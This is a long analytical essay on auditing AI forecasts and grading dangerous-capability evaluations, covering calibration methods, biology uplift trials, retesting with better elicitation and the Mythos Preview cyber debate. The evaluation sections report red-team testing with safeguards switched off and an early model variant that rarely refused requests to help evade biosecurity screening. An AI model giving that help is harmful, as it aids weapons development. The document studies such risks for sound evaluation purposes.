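The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. The researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years when asked for a year, but a 27.5% chance when asked for the probability that it would happen within ten years. An auditor who grades only one format can make the same researchers seem to expect faster or slower progress.

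### Regressions and percentiles

Economists who audit forecasts of growth or inflation often use a regression that Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed in 1969:

outcome = a + b × forecast + error.

If outcomes are modeled as a + b × forecast, the forecasts need no systematic correction when a is 0 and b is 1. Suppose an auditor fits this model to predicted gains on AI benchmarks and finds that a is −10 and b is 1.5. When forecasters predicted a gain of 10 points, the actual gain was about 5, and when they predicted 40, it was about 50. They overestimated progress in slow fields and underestimated it in fast ones. If their forecasts averaged 20 points, the mean signed error would be zero, so an auditor who checked only that figure would have missed both errors.

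The regression needs dozens of questions, so four benchmarks are far too few. The auditor should also use gains in score rather than final scores. A benchmark with high scores this year will probably have high scores next year, so a forecaster who just repeats the current scores can get a slope b close to 1.

A similar regression works for probabilities. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) applied one to 23 yes-or-no questions about AI from Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts. On the central estimate, events that forecasters had given a 70% chance happened about 85% of the time, and events that they had given 30% happened about 15% of the time. The forecasters were underconfident in both directions, but their probabilities were not consistently too high or too low. With so few questions, the margin of error just about includes probabilities that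 matched how often events happened.

Prieto's main subject was a later and larger tournament that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published his analysis, had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Forecasters had given probabilities for the full range of possible values, so Prieto could look up the percentile at which each outcome fell. If an outcome fell at the 80th percentile, forecasters had given an 80% chance to a lower value. If forecasters have no bias in either direction and judge their own uncertainty well, the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If most are above 50, the forecasts were generally too low. The method works equally well for dollars, test scores and numbers of papers.

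Prieto found no evidence that the forecasts erred in one direction across all the questions together. Opposite errors on different subjects offset each other. Forecasters underpredicted progress on benchmarks and overpredicted both computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overpredicted economic indicators such as the stock-market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that.

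Prieto considered whether AI does better on tests than in the world, but gave reasons for caution about that conclusion. One of the questions on computing power used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines lacked the graphics chips that AI relies on. The number of papers in a half-year may depend on when conferences fall. A sponsor who cites these questions as proof of hype about AI would be citing errors about something else. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

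Prieto also noticed that the forecasters were overconfident and sometimes wrong by a wide margin, which none of the tests of direction would have detected. When a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasters had judged their uncertainty well, the second range would have contained about four times as many outcomes as the first.

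### Comparing forecasters with a simple rule

An auditor can also compare forecasters with a simple rule, either "no change", as described earlier, or "the current trend continues". The usual measure is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / rule's score),

where a lower score is better, as with the Brier score. Skill above zero means that the forecaster beat the rule.

The largest test of this kind involving AI comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts on particular dangers, and the others were superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the first 38 questions with known answers.

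Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of all forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but it only narrowly beat "no change" and did not beat the trend. The institute notes that the rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had assigned probabilities of 7% to 20% to the scores that AI later reached on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and experts had assigned 21% to 44%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

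Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and experts 60 times.

Experts therefore expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. An auditor who examined only AI would have seen the experts as better forecasters, when they may simply have been more optimistic about technology. By contrast, *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that AI experts underpredicted progress by even more than the forecasters in the 2021 contest mentioned earlier.

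The choice of rule can also change the verdict. By early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, so a forecaster could extend either the old trend or the new one. Todd (2026) admits in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that his forecasts often landed halfway between the two. An auditor will find them bold compared with the old trend but timid compared with the new one. The auditor should state the rule, and which years it takes the trend from, before calculating anything.

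### Twenty questions that count as two

The methods above treat each question as a separate piece of evidence, but AI benchmarks tend to rise together. Suppose the errors on n questions each have variance s² and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average is

(s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

With independent questions it would be s² / n. So n correlated questions give as much information about the average as

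n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Twenty benchmark questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as 20 / 10.5, or about two. Adding more benchmarks barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/r, which here is exactly two.

When questions are correlated, even a lopsided result can be very weak evidence that forecasts erred in one direction. Suppose forecasters were too low on 16 of 20 questions. If the questions were independent and errors in each direction equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 1% of the time. But if the 20 questions amounted to only two independent ones, the forecasts for both would err in the same direction half the time.

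For the four AI questions in the tournament, the chance of all four outcomes happening depends heavily on how correlated they were. If the superforecasters' probabilities were sound and the outcomes were independent, that chance was about one in 32,000. If all four outcomes depended only on the general pace of AI progress, it could be as high as the probability of the least likely outcome, 2.3%, or about one in 43. For the experts, the figures are one in 500 and one in 12. A sponsor could cite the superforecasters' first figure to call their probabilities almost impossible to defend, or the second to say they had the kind of bad luck that other forecasters have fairly often.

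Nobody seems to have measured r for AI forecasts. Epoch AI notes that models' scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are quite correlated with their scores on the survey's other benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect the same general ability. This makes correlated forecast errors likely, though not certain, since one new training method can raise every score above its forecast in the same year.

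The 421 people in the AI Digest survey all forecast the same few outcomes, so adding more people would have made the median steadier but given no more evidence about whether it was too low. Results from different contests can also overlap. The 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament both included questions on the same two tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, so their results are not fully independent evidence that forecasters expect too little progress.

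An auditor can publish the result for several values of r, such as 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and show at which value the lean stops being convincing. Including largely unrelated questions, from different years and subjects, helps more.

### Forecasts that are too high on purpose

So far the forecaster has been trying to hit the middle of the range, but some people have good reason to aim elsewhere. Suppose a bank's security team has to decide how skilled an AI hacker to prepare for, and each point by which it underestimates the hacker costs nine times as much as each point by which it overestimates. Raising the forecast by a point costs the team 1 if the outcome turns out lower and saves it 9 if the outcome turns out higher. It should keep raising the forecast until the outcome has a 90% chance of being lower, because at that point the expected cost (0.9 × 1) equals the expected saving (0.1 × 9). In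 general, the best figure to state is the percentile

cost of underprediction / (cost of underprediction + cost of overprediction).

Forecasts can err mostly in one direction even when the team's beliefs about AI are accurate and its forecasts suit their purpose. This happens under what statisticians call asymmetric loss, where errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. If underestimating AI does nine times as much harm as overestimating it, a team should state the 90th percentile of the outcomes it considers possible. A team that does this perfectly will be too high nine times out of ten. Its mean signed error will be positive, and a sponsor who suspects exaggeration will appear to have found it. Asymmetric loss can also push forecasts down. An investor who loses nine times as much from expecting too much of AI as from expecting too little should state the 10th percentile,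 and will look like a sceptic.

A forecaster whose figures were mostly too high may argue that underestimating AI would have been worse than overestimating it. This argument could excuse almost any pattern of errors unless the auditor checks how much worse underestimating would have to be. If 90% of the figures were too high, the argument requires an underestimate to be 9 times as bad as an overestimate of the same size. If 99% were too high, it must be 99 times as bad. The auditor can ask the people who used the forecasts whether underestimating AI would have been that much worse for them. The argument is much more credible if the forecaster said at the time that the figure was a cautious upper estimate.

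Leaning in one direction can be reasonable when errors in the other direction have worse consequences, but this applies only to forecasts of quantities. Someone who gives the probability of an event should state what they believe, and leave the consequences to whoever decides how likely a danger must be before it is worth acting on.

### Forecasts that have come due in 2026

Most of the newest results show that forecasters underestimated what AI can do. Many come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd, a panel member, reviewed the panel's record and his own in October 2026.

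Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected, but it scored 94% by September. The panel's median forecast for a set of hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. AI reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

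Even very recent forecasts fell behind. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon for coding tasks at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

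Revenue again grew faster than expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, in which events overall move faster than they have in reality, put the leading company's revenue at $38 billion for September, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The heads of AI companies expected too much too soon, though Todd thinks only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

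Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so his conclusion that nearly everyone's forecasts were too slow fits a view he already held. In his favour, the institute wrote the panel's questions before anyone knew the answers, and he counts his own failures. But he graded forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, and forecasts that are too low can be proved wrong sooner than those that are too high. His own guess of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may still prove too high.

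His explanation also suggests that the misses are less independent than they look. He underestimated results on several benchmarks because of the same doubt about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. A sponsor who now raised all his forecasts would repeat the mistake of the board behind Team B.

The largest surprise was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

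Experts on the panel look much better on the same subject, partly because of how the institute phrased the question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to, by 2040. If the September solution counts, that forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But if those experts thought the event was equally likely each year until it happened, they gave it only about a 6% chance in 2026. A probability with a distant deadline doesn't show whether the event came earlier than forecasters expected, so auditors should ask them for probabilities by several dates where they can.

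One result from this year is hard to grade. It comes from ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters at predicting real events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a panel's median forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters on the test: 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had found that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

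That probably means all three groups underestimated the pace of progress, but AI has only matched the human forecasters, not beaten them, so strictly none of the groups' forecasts has come true yet. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, also objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that with enough AI entrants one will eventually win by luck. The institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

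Auditors can check whether forecasts err in one direction before the outcomes are known, by looking at how forecasters revise them. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's average estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale among experts, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. A single rise may be a sensible reaction to news. If they raised their estimates every year for five years, that would be good evidence that they kept starting too low.

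### What a single verdict would conceal

A sponsor who wants to hear that forecasts were too high can build an honest-looking case from SWE-bench Verified, computing power, research papers, public concern and chief executives' promises. Mathematics, hacking, programming and revenue would serve a sponsor who wants to hear that they were too low. For capability, the evidence that forecasts were too low is stronger, because it comes from several contests and has grown since 2025. But it doesn't show that AI forecasts in general were too low, and a sponsor who raised them all could make some worse. Doubling every forecast in the AI Digest survey would have raised the revenue forecast from $16 billion to $32 billion, very close to the actual figure, but it would also have raised the public concern forecast from 2% to 4%, more than six times the actual figure.

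A single overall verdict would also hide how little anyone has learned about the most serious predictions. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 short-run questions barely correlated with the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100. This may be partly because 38 questions measure skill only roughly, which would make any real connection look weaker. But for now, neither the worried nor the unworried can cite a better record in that tournament as a reason to believe their long-run forecasts.

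Waiting a few years won't settle whether forecasts of catastrophe erred in one direction, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of a catastrophe involving AI by 2030 at 0.3%. Suppose someone else puts it ten times higher, at 3%. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the experts will have given that outcome a probability only 1.03 times as high as the other person did (0.997 / 0.97), which should hardly change anyone's mind.

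## Grading dangerous-capability evaluations

Nobody can yet grade most forecasts of catastrophe, but AI developers make narrower predictions about danger every few weeks. A developer that tests a model for dangerous skills and then releases it is predicting that people won't be able to do much more harm with the model than without it. Auditors can start checking such a prediction within a year or two, but grading it is difficult because it rests on several inferences, and the testers may have got only some of them right.

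Suppose testers ask a model 100 questions about laboratory work and it answers 70 correctly. The developer applies stricter safeguards because it had decided to do so for any model that scored above 60. Two years later, nobody has made a weapon with the model's help, and a sponsor who thinks AI companies exaggerate risks calls the test a false alarm. But the test measured only how well the model answered questions, so the score may have been accurate even though nobody made a weapon.

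### From a model to harm

Testers use elicitation to get a test score from a model, then compare the score with a threshold. They infer how much uplift people would get in the real world and, from that, how much harm would follow. They can err in either direction at each step.

| Step | How it can cause a false alarm | How it can cause a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model to elicitation | Testers switch off safeguards that users can't remove | Testers spend a week on prompting, but attackers will spend months |
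| Elicitation to score | The model saw the questions during training | A broken tool or a formatting error costs the model points |
| Score to threshold | The threshold is so low that a textbook would pass | The threshold is higher than an attacker needs |
| Threshold to uplift | People can get the same help from a search engine | The test covers planning, but the model helps most with troubleshooting |
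| Uplift to harm | The people it helps have no materials or no wish to attack | It helps very few people, but one of them is dangerous |

Errors at different steps can cancel out. If weak elicitation halves a model's score, but the test exaggerates how useful the model is to novices, the developer may correctly conclude that the model is safe to release. An auditor who grades only the conclusion will approve a method that could fail on the next model.

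Which step the auditor grades can decide the finding. A sponsor who expects to find that past evaluations exaggerated the risk will want the auditor to grade the last step, whether attacks followed, because attacks are rare and most warnings will look false. A sponsor who expects to find complacency will prefer the first step, whether the score captured what the model could do, because later testers often get more out of a model and seldom less. The auditor should therefore state which step each verdict covers. "The score was too low" and "the score was right, but it did not predict uplift" are both useful findings, while "the evaluation was wrong" could mean either.

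An auditor first needs to specify which variant of a model is being graded. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. An early variant without the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges rarely refused requests to help evade biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full safeguards had refused such requests all along. An auditor who asks years later whether "the model" would have helped could defend either answer, depending on the variant.

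### Testing the old model again

The most direct way to check an old score is to retest the same model with better elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In the original test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

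The original 5% score greatly understated what the model could do. But the test problems were much simpler than most real software, so this doesn't mean the model was dangerous. A developer that had cited the score as proof of safety would have reasoned badly, though its conclusion might still have been right.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts is

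1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

How many attempts a score should allow depends on the attacker. A hacker can often retry easily and see at once whether an attack worked. A novice following a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks before finding out that it failed, so a score based on ten attempts would exaggerate how much the model helps.

Retesting can also reveal false alarms. If the model had memorised the original questions, it will do worse on new ones of the same difficulty. But another failure can't prove that a model lacks a skill. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations set only a lower bound on ability, because someone may later find a better way to elicit it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, but the cybersecurity result doesn't depend on their views. They also concede that testers assessing the risk of misuse need only be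 better than the likely attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. That is much easier when the attackers are amateurs than when they work for a government.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, work out the consequences of relying on a lower bound. They place danger on a single scale and take the highest level that testers detect as the estimate. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of noticing that a model has passed a threshold is

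1 − e^(−kd),

where d is how far the model has gone past the threshold and k is the sensitivity of the tests. With k = 0.1 per point, testers have a 39% chance of noticing a model 5 points past the threshold and an 86% chance of noticing one 20 points past it. On average, their estimate is about 10 points (1/k) too low.

Bova and colleagues assume that a test never finds more danger than an AI system poses, so their model can't produce false alarms. That assumption suits their study of late warnings. But an auditor who used the model to judge whether testers had been too alarmed or too relaxed would have ruled out "too alarmed" in advance.

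An auditor should ideally retest a model twice, once with the tools that existed when the developer tested it and once with today's. Suppose the model originally scored 5%, and on retesting scores 40% with the old tools and 70% with the new ones. The developer's testers could have found the 35 points between 5% and 40% at the time, so it is fair to hold that gap against them. The other 30 points show how much more capable the model became as people learned to use it, which matters when deciding whether to release a model that can't be withdrawn later. Both retests require a copy of the old model, and its developer may have the only one.

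Average scores can also hide differences between models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. Suppose every model solves the same 80 of 100 tasks, and a new model solves 15 of the other 20, up from its predecessor's five. The overall score rises only from 85 to 95, although the number of hard tasks solved has tripled.

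### Trials of human uplift in biology

A high score shows that a model can answer questions, but not that it helps people do more. To measure that help, called uplift, researchers randomly assign some people to work with AI and others to work without it. Such trials were rare when *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the evidence and described it as nascent and often speculative. Measuring uplift became more urgent in early 2025, when, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

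AI greatly improves novices' scores on computer-based tests. In one trial, novices with ordinary internet access answered about 5% of questions correctly, and those who also had AI answered over 17% correctly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but the confidence interval it gives for that figure is for an odds ratio. Going from 5% to 17% multiplies accuracy by about 3.4. The improvement is large either way, but an audit that compares trials has to use the same measure for all of them.

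The largest laboratory trial gave a less dramatic result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

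Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure as the number of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

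A sponsor who wants to hear that AI gives no uplift can quote the main result, but the trial had little power to detect an effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference and a 64% chance of missing it. If AI had no effect, they would have found no significant difference about 95% of the time. A nonsignificant result is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the odds (0.95 / 0.64). The result is stronger evidence against a tripling of the odds, because it is about 3.5 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it triples them.

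Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large uplift for novices unlikely, but it is compatible with a modest uplift or none. An audit should report the registered result first and the pooled estimate second, because the researchers chose the pooling after seeing how few people had finished.

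Two of the trial's funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work to prevent biological catastrophes. Each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but neither had authority over the trial's design. A sponsor worried about seeming biased could use a similar mix of funders, preferably without giving them a say in whether the results are published.

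### Why the novices failed

Some people took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and which a chatbot can't easily pass on. The participants' ratings support this to some extent, since both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined one task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them. The original study recorded that 56 participants in the AI group had requested the right pieces and that 12 of them finished the task, which suggested a 21% success rate at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some of them wrong. According to the laboratory notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Measured against those 29,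 the success rate at the bench could have been 41%.

That is probably an upper estimate, since people who chose the right DNA may also have been better with their hands. Even so, it places part of the failure at an earlier step. The AI models had often given bad advice on a task that required only a computer, and they handled badly written questions poorly. Experts write most benchmark questions, so a score can overstate what a novice will get from the same model.

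Rodriguez and colleagues work at SecureBio and RAND, and they might have preferred to find that AI will soon matter more. Nine days earlier, three SecureBio scientists and their colleagues had argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that a lack of laboratory experience does little to prevent misuse, because the simplest route requires only basic skills. But the recoding is based on what participants wrote down, and someone who expected the opposite result could repeat it without knowing SecureBio's counts.

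Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. The trial tested mid-2025 models, so it can show whether a developer was too alarmed or too relaxed about those models, but not whether a 2026 model is safe.

METR, where one of the trial's senior authors works, gives other reasons for caution. Participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI, and 40% of those who had it never uploaded an image to the model. A determined attacker would have more time and reason to learn. But the organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The trial could therefore understate or overstate the uplift in a real attack. It also tested only novices, and a trial with teams of experts would be much harder to run.

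Amazon's researchers have tested a wider range of weapons, but only through written plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people with limited training planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks using either a search engine or an AI model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The instructions sometimes matched expert quality, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

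The study measured the benefit of AI separately for people starting a plan and people improving one, across four kinds of weapon, which makes at least eight comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. Auditors of a study like this should check whether its rule for declaring uplift allowed for the number of comparisons.

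### Forecasts of uplift and what happened

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts on biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts expected AI to take until after 2030 to match such a team, but further testing for the study suggested that o3 had already done so by April 2025.

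The institute also asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median forecasts for the share of participants who would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
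| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to both success rates, and virologists did worst. But the virologists' medians imply the smallest relative uplift, which is closest to both the trial's result and the pooled estimate of 1.4. In percentage points, the superforecasters were slightly closer. They expected AI to add 8 points and the virologists expected 10, but the success rate was 1.4 points lower with AI than without it. The groups of forecasters were small, with only 17 virologists, so none of these rankings is secure. An auditor grading forecasts of uplift should decide whether to grade the success rates, the difference between them or their ratio before seeing which group each choice favours.

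The two studies suggest that forecasters expected AI to pass a difficult biology test later than it did, and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Different people made the two sets of forecasts, so the two errors may not occur together in any one group. Still, a sponsor that expected either error could get that answer by choosing which study to audit.

The trial changed respondents' risk estimates only slightly. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, respondents gave a median of only 0.7%. They expected the risk to rise by less than the fivefold uplift in the laboratory, because an attacker also needs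 materials, a motive and a way to avoid detection.

Parry and colleagues' respondents gave a median estimate of 0.3% after o3 had reached the test level that experts in the earlier study had linked, along with other abilities, to a risk of 1.5%. The figures don't contradict each other, because the two groups contained different people and considered slightly different events. But the difference is a reason to doubt that passing the test was as important as the earlier experts had expected.

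### Recorded misuse

Auditors can also compare an evaluation with what people later did with the model. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. If a developer had assured the public that nobody would try this, the assurance would now look wrong. The cases also show a limit of the trials, because these users were scientists and Hong and colleagues had tested novices.

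Five cases can't show how much AI helped, because the scientists might have done the same work without it. The number also depends on how hard Anthropic looks and how it defines a worrying case. Five detections suggest about ten cases in total if Anthropic detects half of them, but about 100 if it detects one in 20. Some of the five may also have been legitimate research. When people run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, the developer has no records to search.

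A lack of recorded misuse is even weaker evidence. The safeguards may have worked, attackers may have chosen another model, or nobody may have tried. As with forecasts of catastrophe, even ten years without a large human-caused epidemic would barely favour an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5%. Auditors should use recorded misuse mainly to find kinds of attack or attacker that the tests left out, because a single well-documented case is enough to identify one.

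### What a higher risk rating records

Developers' decisions about risk ratings and safeguards can be precautions, so they don't necessarily show whether a model has a dangerous capability. In the AI Digest survey described earlier, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and chemical danger to "high" by the end of 2025. OpenAI did so in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. The company called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution two months earlier, when it applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model.

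A company's decision to change its model's rating depends on how cautious the company is as well as on what the model can do. Suppose two companies have identical models, and both think there is a 20% chance that their model could help a novice build a weapon. One applies strict safeguards when that chance exceeds 10%, the other when it exceeds 50%. Only the first company raises its rating, though the danger is the same. A company can also change its rating because it has finished building the safeguards, or because a rival has changed its rating.

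OpenAI's decision can be used to grade a forecast about OpenAI. The 30% forecast was too low only in the sense that the event happened. The decision doesn't show that respondents underestimated the danger, and a sponsor who wants to conclude that would need evidence from retests or uplift trials.

Sponsors could misuse the same decision in the opposite direction by calling the rating a false alarm. Hong and colleagues were running their trial when OpenAI raised its rating, and they found no significant uplift on their main measure. But OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule out the danger, and the trial didn't rule it out either. It tested harmless substitutes for a dangerous task, and its margin of error included a more than twofold improvement.

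### Claude Mythos Preview

A single claim about danger can need two grades, as the argument over Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it also launched Project Glasswing, an effort costing more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests and had been released without leading to a catastrophe.

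In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that the argument had treated as one: finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, which means turning the flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws, and about seven months ahead of the existing trend. Epoch AI concluded that this jump was real and large.

It was unclear how much better models had become at finding flaws, because both reports of new flaws and spending on the search rose sharply during Project Glasswing. Suppose a company finds 100 flaws with $1 million in one year and 400 with $4 million in the next, using a new model. The number of flaws found per dollar is the same, so the extra spending may explain the whole increase. A fair test would give the old and new models the same budget and the same software.

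The sceptics were right that some benchmarks didn't set Mythos Preview apart. Their argument about GPT-5.5 was weaker, because they treated the lack of a catastrophe as evidence about what the model could do. Attackers may need months to make use of a model, and defenders can use it too. Being "seven months ahead" also doesn't settle whether Anthropic exaggerated. A seven-month lead matters a great deal if the owners of old software need a year to repair it, though it may sound small to someone who follows AI.

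Government testers also got mixed results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found the largest improvement in simulated attacks that require many steps. But the technology journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The simulated networks were vulnerable, so success against them set only a lower bound on the model's skill.

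No uplift trial can yet fill that gap for Mythos Preview. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for AISI in which 157 people, half of them using AI tools, attempted hacking challenges. The design is well suited to measuring how much AI helps less skilled attackers, but the trial ended in January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced the model.

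### Reports that claim more than their tests support

Auditors can only grade an evaluation if the developer explained how it got from the results to the conclusion, and many developers haven't. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices meaningfully with known biological threats. It reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on several tests, but didn't say what result would have meant that the model had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of dangerous capability, and published results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the company's threshold for biological weapons, but mostly didn't explain what its thresholds on individual tests meant.

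All three companies may have been right about their models, but if a company doesn't say which result would have changed its mind, an auditor can't later establish whether its reasoning failed. The problem was widespread. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that compared developers' reports with a standard for describing chemical and biological tests and found that no report fully met it. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report in 2026 suggests that the problem persists.

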